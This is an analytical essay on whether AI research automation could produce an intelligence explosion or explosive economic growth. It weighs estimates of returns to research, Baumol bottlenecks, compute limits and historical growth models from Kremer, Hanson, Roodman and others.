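When efficiency and research inputs both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, but both growth rates are uncertain.

The published estimates of efficiency growth that they list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If inputs triple each year, the low estimate implies an r of 0.4 and the high one an r of 2.1. The low estimate covers only the main training run of small models, for which the same researchers found slower progress than for large ones, while the high one covers the whole process of making a model. It isn't clear which estimate should go into the equation.

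Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency growth matters more than any other input. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw every input from its plausible range. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurs in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

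Research effort is also hard to measure. The number of people AI companies employ doubles or triples each year, but that includes staff who do no research. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI systems as research assistants, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If such assistants are now a sizeable part of research effort, Cunningham and colleagues' assumption of threefold growth is now too low, and r is lower than they calculate.

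A count of published papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, the shortcuts between layers that came from computer vision. A count of company researchers leaves out universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, and there is no good reason to expect them to cancel.

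Even if the vision study's estimate were exact, it might describe the wrong quantity. The study measured how much computing a system needs to be trained, whereas the step L = C · A depends on how much an AI researcher needs to run. Training and running efficiency often improve together, and Forethought points out that developers can trade one for the other by training larger models. But training a system with less computing does not automatically allow more copies of it to run.

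Applying the Jones equation to full automation also means extrapolating well beyond the historical data, in which research effort rose by perhaps a factor of two or three each year. Full automation might multiply that effort several hundred times at once. The equation sets no limit on what a large enough workforce can do in a short time, so with enough researchers it would allow ten years of progress in five minutes. No real laboratory could do that, because experiments take time to run.

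### The strength of the loop today

The condition r > 1 applies when AI does all the research, so that 1% more algorithmic efficiency supplies 1% more research effort. People still do much of the work, and Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how strong the link is in the meantime. With a few simplifying assumptions, they rewrite their condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three numbers:

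return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI response to efficiency > 1

They set r, the return to research, to 1. They estimate the last number, 6.5, from how models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise with the computing used to train them. At that value, 1% more training computing raises the index by about 0.065 points, and they assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must bring 1% more research effort, which gives their threshold of about 15% per point.

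Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this standard, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make do with a longer comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 16 points below Opus 4.8, and studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, and the product is

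1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

A 1% improvement in algorithms increased research effort by at most about 0.6%, so r would have had to exceed roughly 1.7 for the loop to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the product is below 0.3. Engineering is also only one part of research, so research as a whole sped up less than engineering did. Both corrections strengthen the case against a current acceleration.

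However, 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If, hypothetically, productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have raised productivity by about 19%, which is above the threshold. The result also depends on r. If algorithmic efficiency really grows tenfold a year while inputs triple, r is 2.1 and the product rises from 0.6 to about 1.2. The calibration is reasonable evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining on average in 2025 and early 2026, but rather weak evidence about the months since.

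### Years of progress in a single year

Forethought's simulation estimates how much progress might accelerate if full automation arrived and hardware then stopped growing. It defines full automation as replacing every human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, so cognitive labour rises 900-fold.

Progress would speed up far less than that. Forethought assumes that cognitive labour accounts for half of software progress and computing for experiments for the other half, so thinking 30 times faster speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers helps less, because they duplicate one another's work. With λ at 0.6, the extra researchers speed up progress by a factor of 30^(0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 2.8. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times faster. A handful of AI researchers, questioned in two different ways,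 gave estimates of 10 and 28 times. The simulation uses a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

After this initial jump, r determines whether the pace rises or falls. Forethought also assumes that software has a ceiling and that r declines steadily to zero as software approaches it. At the median values, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the last. The acceleration ends a sixth of the way to the ceiling, after training efficiency has risen roughly 70-fold.

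Estimates of the ceiling on training efficiency are mostly guesswork. Forethought supposes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. It also supposes that human learning is far from optimal, for example because people spend little of their time studying what they will later work on and their lifespans limit how much they can learn. Allowing for wide uncertainty, these assumptions leave room for training efficiency to improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion. By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years.

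The simulation gives a probability of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about 20% that at least ten years would. A year of progress here means the combined gains from hardware and software in a recent year. Because Forethought attributes half of those gains to software, three years of progress in one requires software to advance six times as fast as before.

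Most of that 60% comes from the initial jump. Under Forethought's assumptions, if the pace stayed constant after automation, with no feedback, there would be a 60% chance of a jump larger than sixfold and a 17% chance of one larger than 20-fold, the size needed to fit ten years of progress into one. The full simulation gives 57% and 18%. Over a whole year, the runs that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down or approach the ceiling.

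Feedback matters more over shorter periods. The simulation gives a 41% chance that three years of progress would fit into four months, about twice the chance at a constant pace. It gives a 12% chance of ten years of progress in four months, which would be impossible at a constant pace. Someone convinced that r is below 1 should therefore give much less weight to these short bursts, but could still accept a good part of the full-year forecast as a one-off speed-up.

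Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers. One reason they might be too high is that weaker AI systems would have made many of the easier improvements before full automation, though a version of the model with gradual automation leads to much the same conclusion. The numbers might also be too low, because the simulation leaves out hardware growth, which would probably continue.

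### Experiments instead of historical fits

More years of the same data would not determine the value of r, because researchers, computing and training data have all grown together, so their effects on efficiency can't be separated. This is a serious gap because an explosion driven by software alone would increase only the supply of researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, then compare how much progress each team makes. If teams with twice the labour and the same computing hardly do better, adding AI researchers will not help much either. Using AI labour in place of human labour would make the experiment cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. A randomised trial could also measure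 how one more ECI point affects research productivity, the number in their calibration for which Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence.

Researchers could test the role of data similarly, by training old and new algorithms on the same text. If most of the improvement disappeared, past gains would have come largely from better data, and r would depend on whether AI systems can keep producing it.

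Some improvements in algorithms appear only in very large models, so a team that experiments only on small models could miss them, or overrate methods that fail in larger ones. A test at full scale would need as much computing power as training a leading model, and only a few companies have that much.

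## Slow steps that hold back fast ones

Expensive experiments are one example of a general obstacle. When part of a process speeds up and the rest does not, the slow parts take up a growing share of the total time or cost, and eventually they limit how fast the whole process can go. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

Suppose a job takes a person ten days and a machine can do nine days' worth of the work. If the machine works ten times as fast as a person, the job takes 1.9 days, about five times faster than before. If it works a hundred times as fast, the job takes 1.09 days. Even an infinitely fast machine would leave one day of human work, so the job can't be done more than ten times faster unless that human work shrinks. If the machine could also do nine-tenths of the remaining day's work, the limit would rise to a hundred times faster.

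If the work left to humans stays fixed, research can therefore have a large one-off speed-up, but it can't sustain its own acceleration as long as ideas keep getting harder to find, because research effort reaches a limit while the difficulty keeps rising. For the acceleration to continue, the work left to humans has to keep shrinking.

### Weak links in the economy

Baumol observed that sectors with rapid productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors with slow growth expand. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies this to automation. Machines may take over one task after another and do each very well, but growth still depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. In models of this kind, explosive growth generally requires full automation.

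Slow steps have limited the economic gains from faster computers. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation is behind most models of AI research, on this point. An ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, and US growth stayed near 2% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) says this is because a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such tasks weak links, and thinks growth will speed up only once machines can do the vast majority of them.

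Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, look for the same pattern in data on key sectors of the US economy. They treat production as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, and assume that the tasks firms automate are on average those with the highest labour costs. At the level of individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. So automation helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. A Markus' Academy summary of a talk by the two economists, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes about half of past growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti's paper is a preliminary draft, and they warn that its numbers may change.

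Jones and Tonetti's projections vary a great deal. Coey (2026), in the critical essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the paper's forecast that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario. He expects at least 30%, partly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine. Much of this disagreement is about how long the weak links will last, which past growth data do little to settle.

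The record is strong evidence that one input to an economy can improve enormously without making the economy grow much faster. It is weaker evidence that the same is true of AI research, which involves far fewer kinds of task than an economy does, most of them done on computers. AI companies could speed up their own research while hospitals and building sites carried on much as before.

### Two conditions instead of one

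In the Jones equation, L measures only the quantity of research labour, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His own model divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI progress helps by raising capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is the amount of work that a unit of computing does on those tasks.

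AI capability cannot sustain an acceleration by itself. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough computing power to run the equivalent of 900 more. However many new tasks its AI learns, the company never gets more than 1,000 researchers' worth of work, because it spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

Efficiency alone runs into the Baumol effect. If AI labour became unlimited, the human researchers would all move to the tasks that AI could not do, and research capacity would reach a ceiling of

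L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. If σ is 0, it does not make up for it at all. With α at 90%, the ceiling is then ten times the human workforce, as in the ten-day job. But Tadepalli sets σ to 0.61, a value from an economic model of AI automation, and at that value the ceiling is about 370 times the workforce. The same unautomated tenth can thus be a tight limit or a very loose one, and nobody has measured σ for AI research.

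Acceleration can sustain itself only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both efficiency (the r > 1 condition again) and the ceiling set by human-only tasks. A surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in the other.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulation draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
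| Both at once | – | – | 49% |

Since there is no complete list of AI research tasks, Tadepalli estimates capability from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete at a given success rate, here 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures these horizons on a set of mostly software and research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and that research work has the same spread of task lengths as METR's set. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. He attributes only 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to larger training runs.

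The capability estimate of 3.45 seems high enough, but it depends on little data. The 60% figure comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If the fit includes every task above one hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead has almost the same effect. With both changes, which are at the edge of Tadepalli's own ranges, the returns fall to about 0.5 and capability becomes the obstacle. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, and research that lacks these features may well be the last thing AI learns.

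The 49% figure is the share of draws from input ranges Tadepalli chose to span the published estimates, so other reasonable ranges would give a different percentage. He says explicitly that it is not the probability of an explosion. He thinks the data are too noisy to support a precise probability, even for someone who takes the model literally, and that they describe past rather than current AI development. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, which holds in 80% of draws.

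The model may also be too pessimistic, because it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. An AI system that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

Tadepalli's model includes the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing for their experiments, which he regards as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far labour can replace experimental computing in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* More labour might help because researchers with more time to think can plan experiments better and run fewer of them.

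Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If it is above 1, a growing supply of AI researchers can keep research effort growing on fixed hardware, and whether progress accelerates depends on r. If it is below 1, fixed hardware eventually limits research effort however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find that a fixed human workforce could have produced one without AI. They find this fairly implausible, and the data on falling research productivity are also evidence against it.

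The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Measured this way, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other.

Whitfill and Wu then count experiments instead of units of computing. As the leading models grew, the cost of a nearly full-size experiment rose faster than wages. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, as one would expect if labour could not replace it. The estimated elasticity is now −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra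 experiments.

These estimates support opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. For the second estimate, this implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which they admit could make the result badly wrong.

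An elasticity below 1 between labour and computing can also leave room for large gains. If the two start with equal weight in Whitfill and Wu's equation, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is now the elasticity between them. This limit allows no gain at σ = 0, a doubling at 0.5, a 16-fold increase at 0.8 and a 512-fold increase at 0.9. When Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently, their first estimate of σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89. At 0.89, fixed hardware would eventually stop an explosion, but research effort could grow several hundredfold first.

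Defenders of the scenario can reply that better algorithms reduce the computing that experiments need, but this helps only with experiments on models of a fixed ability. If a new method halves the computing needed to train such a model, the same hardware can train twice as many. If researchers need to experiment at the size of the newest models, the number of experiments depends on the ratio of research computing to the computing for one full training run. Better algorithms make both more effective by the same factor, so that number stays the same.

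Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. A fixed advantage like this would not remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's model, but AI researchers who kept getting better at learning from small tests could gradually ease it.

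### Gains that grow with scale

Some of the most important past improvements would have looked modest in small tests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained older language-model designs and compared them with newer ones. The most important comparison was between the LSTM, the dominant design before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly easy standard, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gap would have been about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017.

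Algorithmic progress since 2012 adds up to a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency when extrapolated to 2023 budgets. The change from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of training text accounts for a further factor of 3.7. The benefit of both depends on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. Everything else contributes a factor of only 2.6. Small models gained less than 100-fold over the same period.

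This affects the estimates of r, because the growth rate of efficiency depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues take a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same extra technique, which doubles their efficiency at any size. These models become 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, even though nobody has invented anything new, because the Transformer's advantage widens with size. They are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. Tadepalli's average gives a weight of one-sixth to the part of past progress that does not depend on scale. If he had used only that part, his efficiency returns would have been about 0.1 instead of 1.07.

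Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing could substantially slow algorithmic progress. This is a problem for an explosion driven by software alone, in which hardware stays fixed. Some past efficiency gains came from applying known ideas at larger scales, and gains of that kind would stop.

Large gains could still be possible on fixed hardware. A company that had been using LSTMs at 2023 scale and then discovered the Transformer would have gained most of the 352-fold improvement at once, without buying any new chips. Similar gains in future depend on whether other designs of that importance exist and whether AI researchers could recognise them in tests small enough for the available hardware.

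The numbers are uncertain because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the totals are sensitive to the slope of the extrapolation. The analysis also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and later models that reason at length before answering.

### The time around the loop

A slow step can also hold back the feedback loop by taking time. Suppose each generation of AI needs three months of research and one month of training. Even if research took no time, training would still take a month, so new generations could arrive at most four times as often.

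Ord shows that such a minimum rules out finite-time blow-up. He treats progress as a series of trips around the loop, each with a duration, or generation time, and a gain in capability. Capability reaches infinity by a definite date only if the durations add up to a finite total while the gains add up to an infinite one.

The size of the gains has little effect on whether capability becomes infinite in a finite time. If successive trips take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the durations have no finite sum, so capability is finite at every date, even if each trip multiplies it by a larger astronomical number than the last. If the nth trip instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only very slightly shorter, the durations add up to about 100 years, and capability becomes infinite at that point even if the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

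So blow-up requires the generation time to fall towards zero fast enough. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely. Some loops are very short; for example, an AI system might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. But those tools are a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and improving them repeatedly would soon stop helping. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

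Acceleration without blow-up is still possible, and Ord's example of it gives an idea of how fast such growth could be:

dA/dt = A × log(A)

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A equals log(A). This rate is also the speed at which log(A) rises, so log(A) rises at a speed equal to its own size and therefore grows exponentially. Each time log(A) doubles, A is squared. If A starts at 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million at equal intervals. Ord suggests that AI research might behave like this if each researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew.

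He finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several phases. The growth rate would rise while automation shortened the loop from human to machine speeds. Once the loop could get no shorter, capability would grow exponentially at a very fast rate, then level off as AI approached some ceiling. An observer in the early phase could not infer from rising growth rates that capability would become infinite. Even if monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in the same way, capability would always stay finite.

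However, progress can be dangerous even if it accelerates only briefly. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, every year would bring a decade of progress at the human-only rate. The ten-day job allows the same tenfold speed-up when humans still do a tenth of the work.

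## Steady modern growth and the long acceleration before it

US income per person has grown at close to 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, and the spread of electricity, cars, computers and the internet did not speed it up. At that rate, income doubles about every 35 years. Someone in 1900 who predicted that growth would continue at the same pace would have been very accurate. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) gives an average of 1.7% since 1820.

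Over a longer period, growth sped up greatly. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* estimates that total world output took about 1,000 years to double after the year 0. The next doublings took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The last of these ended in 1975, and since then each doubling has taken around 20 years.

Sceptics of an explosion tend to extrapolate from the steady record, and those who defend the idea tend to extrapolate from the accelerating one. The two records conflict less than they seem to, because the steady one tracks income per person and the accelerating one tracks total output. Total output is population multiplied by income per person, and until about 1800 nearly all its growth came from population. The world economy could therefore accelerate for thousands of years while the typical person got no richer.

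### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration by a feedback loop between population and technology. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use an idea once one person has had it, so technology should improve faster. Better technology then feeds more people.

His basic model starts with output from a fixed amount of land:

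Y = A · p^α

Here A is technology, p is population, and α is below 1 because each extra farmer on the same land adds less food. When income per person rises above a certain level, more children survive and the population grows until income falls back. If α is 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people at the same income.

Kremer then assumes that everyone is equally likely to invent something, so technology grows at a rate of g · p, where g is a constant. Together, the two assumptions give

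growth rate of p = g · p / (1 − α)

A population twice as large therefore grows at twice the percentage rate. This is hyperbolic growth, and the 1960 forecast of an infinite population by 2026 came from a similar equation.

Kremer's population estimates go back a million years. They show that population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, 0.073% until 1600 and about 2% in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, there should have been no such relation.

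Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another, which provided another test. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most land and presumably the most people to begin with, also had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. Kremer puts the probability of this order arising by chance at 1 in 24.

The model matches the order of the regions better than their actual population densities. To match the Old World's population density in 1500, Kremer had to make the effect of population on growth about six times as strong as in his world data. Even then, the model gave the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometre, compared with a historical estimate of 0.36. Larger regions may also have had more plants and animals suitable for farming, an advantage separate from having more inventors.

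### Separate steps or a single curve

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) described the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the last. Hanson took the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest with newer ones, and fitted exponential curves to 54 data points going back to 2 million BC.

In one version he simply added the curves together, so that the fastest eventually dominates. In the version he prefers, he combined an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as

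(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1 this is a plain sum, and a lower value makes the transition more gradual.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In Hanson's preferred version, farming displaces hunting fairly abruptly around 4900 BC, but industry spreads so gradually that it doesn't become the larger part of the economy until 2020. For comparison, Hanson adds that the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared.

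Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another mode brought a similar increase, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his December 2000 revision, Hanson puts the doubling time in days. Only three past ratios support this forecast, and one of them compares economic growth with the growth of brains.

The model has a poor record on timing. Its preferred version implies that the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996, based on how much the economy grew during earlier modes. It also implies that world output should have doubled about every 13 years in the early twenty-first century, but by Roodman's figures the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

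Roodman fitted a single curve instead. His basic equation is

growth rate of y = s · y^B

where y is gross world product, the total output of the world economy, and s is a constant. He estimates B at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC, which means that the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles. He also added random shocks, so that an epidemic, for example, could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

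The fitted model projects that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047. It gives a probability of about 10^−69 that output never explodes, assuming the same equation still holds. Even a 1% chance that the equation no longer holds would be reason to disregard that figure. Roodman says the projection looks crazy and conflicts with the laws of physics. He regards it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

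Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his model's predictions. Only a fifth would fall in that band if the model had the right amount of randomness, so the fit is closer than it should be. One possible reason is that the ancient estimates are smoother than ancient history was.

### How the Malthusian pattern ended

Until about 1800, better technology made populations larger but not richer. The economist Thomas Malthus described the mechanism in 1798, and Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested it in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* with data from different countries for the years 1 to 1500. They needed differences in technology that population had not caused, so they used the date at which each region took up farming, which depended partly on how many wild species suitable for farming lived there.

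Regions with a longer history of farming had much denser populations in 1500, but their incomes were not detectably higher. The estimated effects on income were about a tenth as large as those on population. Income figures from that period are rough, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but not one close to the size of the effect on population.

Income per person has risen about tenfold in the past two centuries, but a sceptic in 1750 could have cited thousands of years of evidence that inventions don't permanently raise living standards. Iron tools, the plough and the printing press had all come into general use, and most people were still poor.

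The pattern had depended on population growing fast enough to use up each gain. Kremer shows how the feedback loop could end this. More people produced faster technological progress, but population can only grow so fast. Once technology improved faster than population could catch up, incomes rose. At higher incomes people began to have fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition, and world population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s.

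So a regularity can last for millennia and still fail within a few generations. But a forecaster in 1750 would have needed some reason to think that population growth could no longer keep up, and someone who forecasts an explosion today needs a comparable reason.

### Why modern growth stayed steady

The demographic transition also cut the feedback loop, because extra output no longer increased population. In the Jones equation, growth then depends on how fast the research workforce expands for other reasons. Tom Davidson, who studied the prospects for explosive growth at the funder Open Philanthropy, argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that models in which ideas get harder to find predict acceleration while extra output increases population, but do not imply that growth should have sped up since 1880. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*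 (Davidson, 2021) uses the same reasoning to explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed.

Roodman finds steady modern growth harder to explain than the acceleration before it. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet growth in income per person hardly changed. If population growth determines income growth, income growth should have slowed too.

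One answer is that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, grew much faster than population because a growing share of the country's resources went into research. That share cannot rise forever. On this account, growth stayed at about 2% because the research workforce grew as problems got harder, and without a new source of researchers growth would eventually slow. The record is therefore weaker evidence for future 2% growth than its length suggests.

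### Workers that an economy can build

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI could restore the broken link. Rich countries do not turn extra income into extra children, but they could turn it into extra AI workers by building more computers. In their model, output is

Y = A · K^η

where K is everything the economy can build, and η is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. Once AI can do people's work, K includes the workers. Part of output also pays for research, which raises A with returns r.

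Investment raises output by adding inputs to production and by improving technology. In the long run, increasing every input that output can buy by 1% raises output by η + r percent. If that sum is above 1, output grows by a larger percentage than the inputs did, the next round of investment is larger still, and growth accelerates.

When human labour is fixed and only machines can accumulate, η is about 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of 0.32 for the US economy, so η + r is 0.62 and growth fades. If AI can do all the work, doubling the number of machines and AI workers should roughly double output even with no new ideas. That makes η about 1 and η + r about 1.32. Growth still accelerates if η is as low as 0.69.

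This condition is much easier to meet than the r > 1 that a software explosion needs, because the economy can make up for harder problems by building more workers. But the loop is slower, since it requires building factories, chips and power stations.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy with no technological progress. They assume the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations per second, so an equivalent AI worker would cost roughly $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. An economy that invested 20% of its output could then grow by 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth. Growth would speed up once, to a new steady rate.

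The result depends heavily on the cost per worker. At $150,000, the economy would have to invest all of its output to grow that fast, according to the same formula. The $15,000 figure covers computing and electricity but not the robot bodies that a good deal of work would require.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that human populations could not double in much less than 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility, though machine labour might remove this limit on economic growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They caution against putting much confidence in that estimate, because the models have never been tested under such conditions and because regulation or shortages of land and energy could slow growth.

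### Guesses about ancient populations

The case for restoring the link is weaker if the link never produced the acceleration. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

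An error in one of these population estimates can remove the acceleration. Kremer's series puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, which implies growth of about 0.037% a year before the year 1 and 0.061% after it. If the true population in the year 1 was one and a half times as large, growth slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%.

The fits by different economists rely on overlapping data, so they are not independent confirmation either. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), De Long built his output series on Kremer's population estimates, and Hanson used De Long's series. The economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for the years before 1500 draw heavily on the same 1978 book that supplied most of Kremer's.

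Kremer partly defends his result by arguing that random errors make his relation look weaker, because overestimating population in one period makes the growth that follows look too slow. He also thinks the compilers of the data pictured bursts of growth after major inventions, followed by plateaus, which would count against his smooth curve. But these arguments don't help if the figures for whole millennia are guesses.

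Garfinkel thinks the evidence fits a single break around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. Kremer's own tests give this some support, since they detect a break at 1800 if the data stop in 1960, though not in the full series. If the break happened only once, for reasons peculiar to that time, we can learn little from it about when another might come.

A long reply to Garfinkel accepts that the data from 1 to 1500 are mostly unusable, but argues that less follows from this than Garfinkel claims. Growth clearly sped up over longer periods, and it kept speeding up after 1500, when the figures are better. A model with three separate exponentials also has more adjustable parameters than a smooth curve, so a close fit is weaker evidence for it. Roodman, in his own reply, concedes that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than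 an ordinary argument.

Even if Garfinkel is right, growth could still speed up again. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that if history consists of separate growth modes, it is natural to ask whether a faster one could follow. The poor data do undermine any forecast with a date, such as 2047. They matter less to the argument about AI labour, which depends on whether AI can replace workers and on present-day estimates of η and r.

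### Nordhaus's search for early signs

If computing were about to transform economic growth, national statistics might show early signs. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for them in US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015. The cost of computing had fallen by an average of 53% a year since 1940, but he argues that this alone need not speed up the economy, which also depends on labour, energy and materials.

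The outcome in his model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information can replace these other inputs. If it is above 1, the economy relies more and more on ever-cheaper computing, and growth keeps rising. If it is below 1, the other inputs hold growth back, and progress in computing eventually stops mattering. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information technology improving by 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years.

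| Possible sign | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear: elasticity close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
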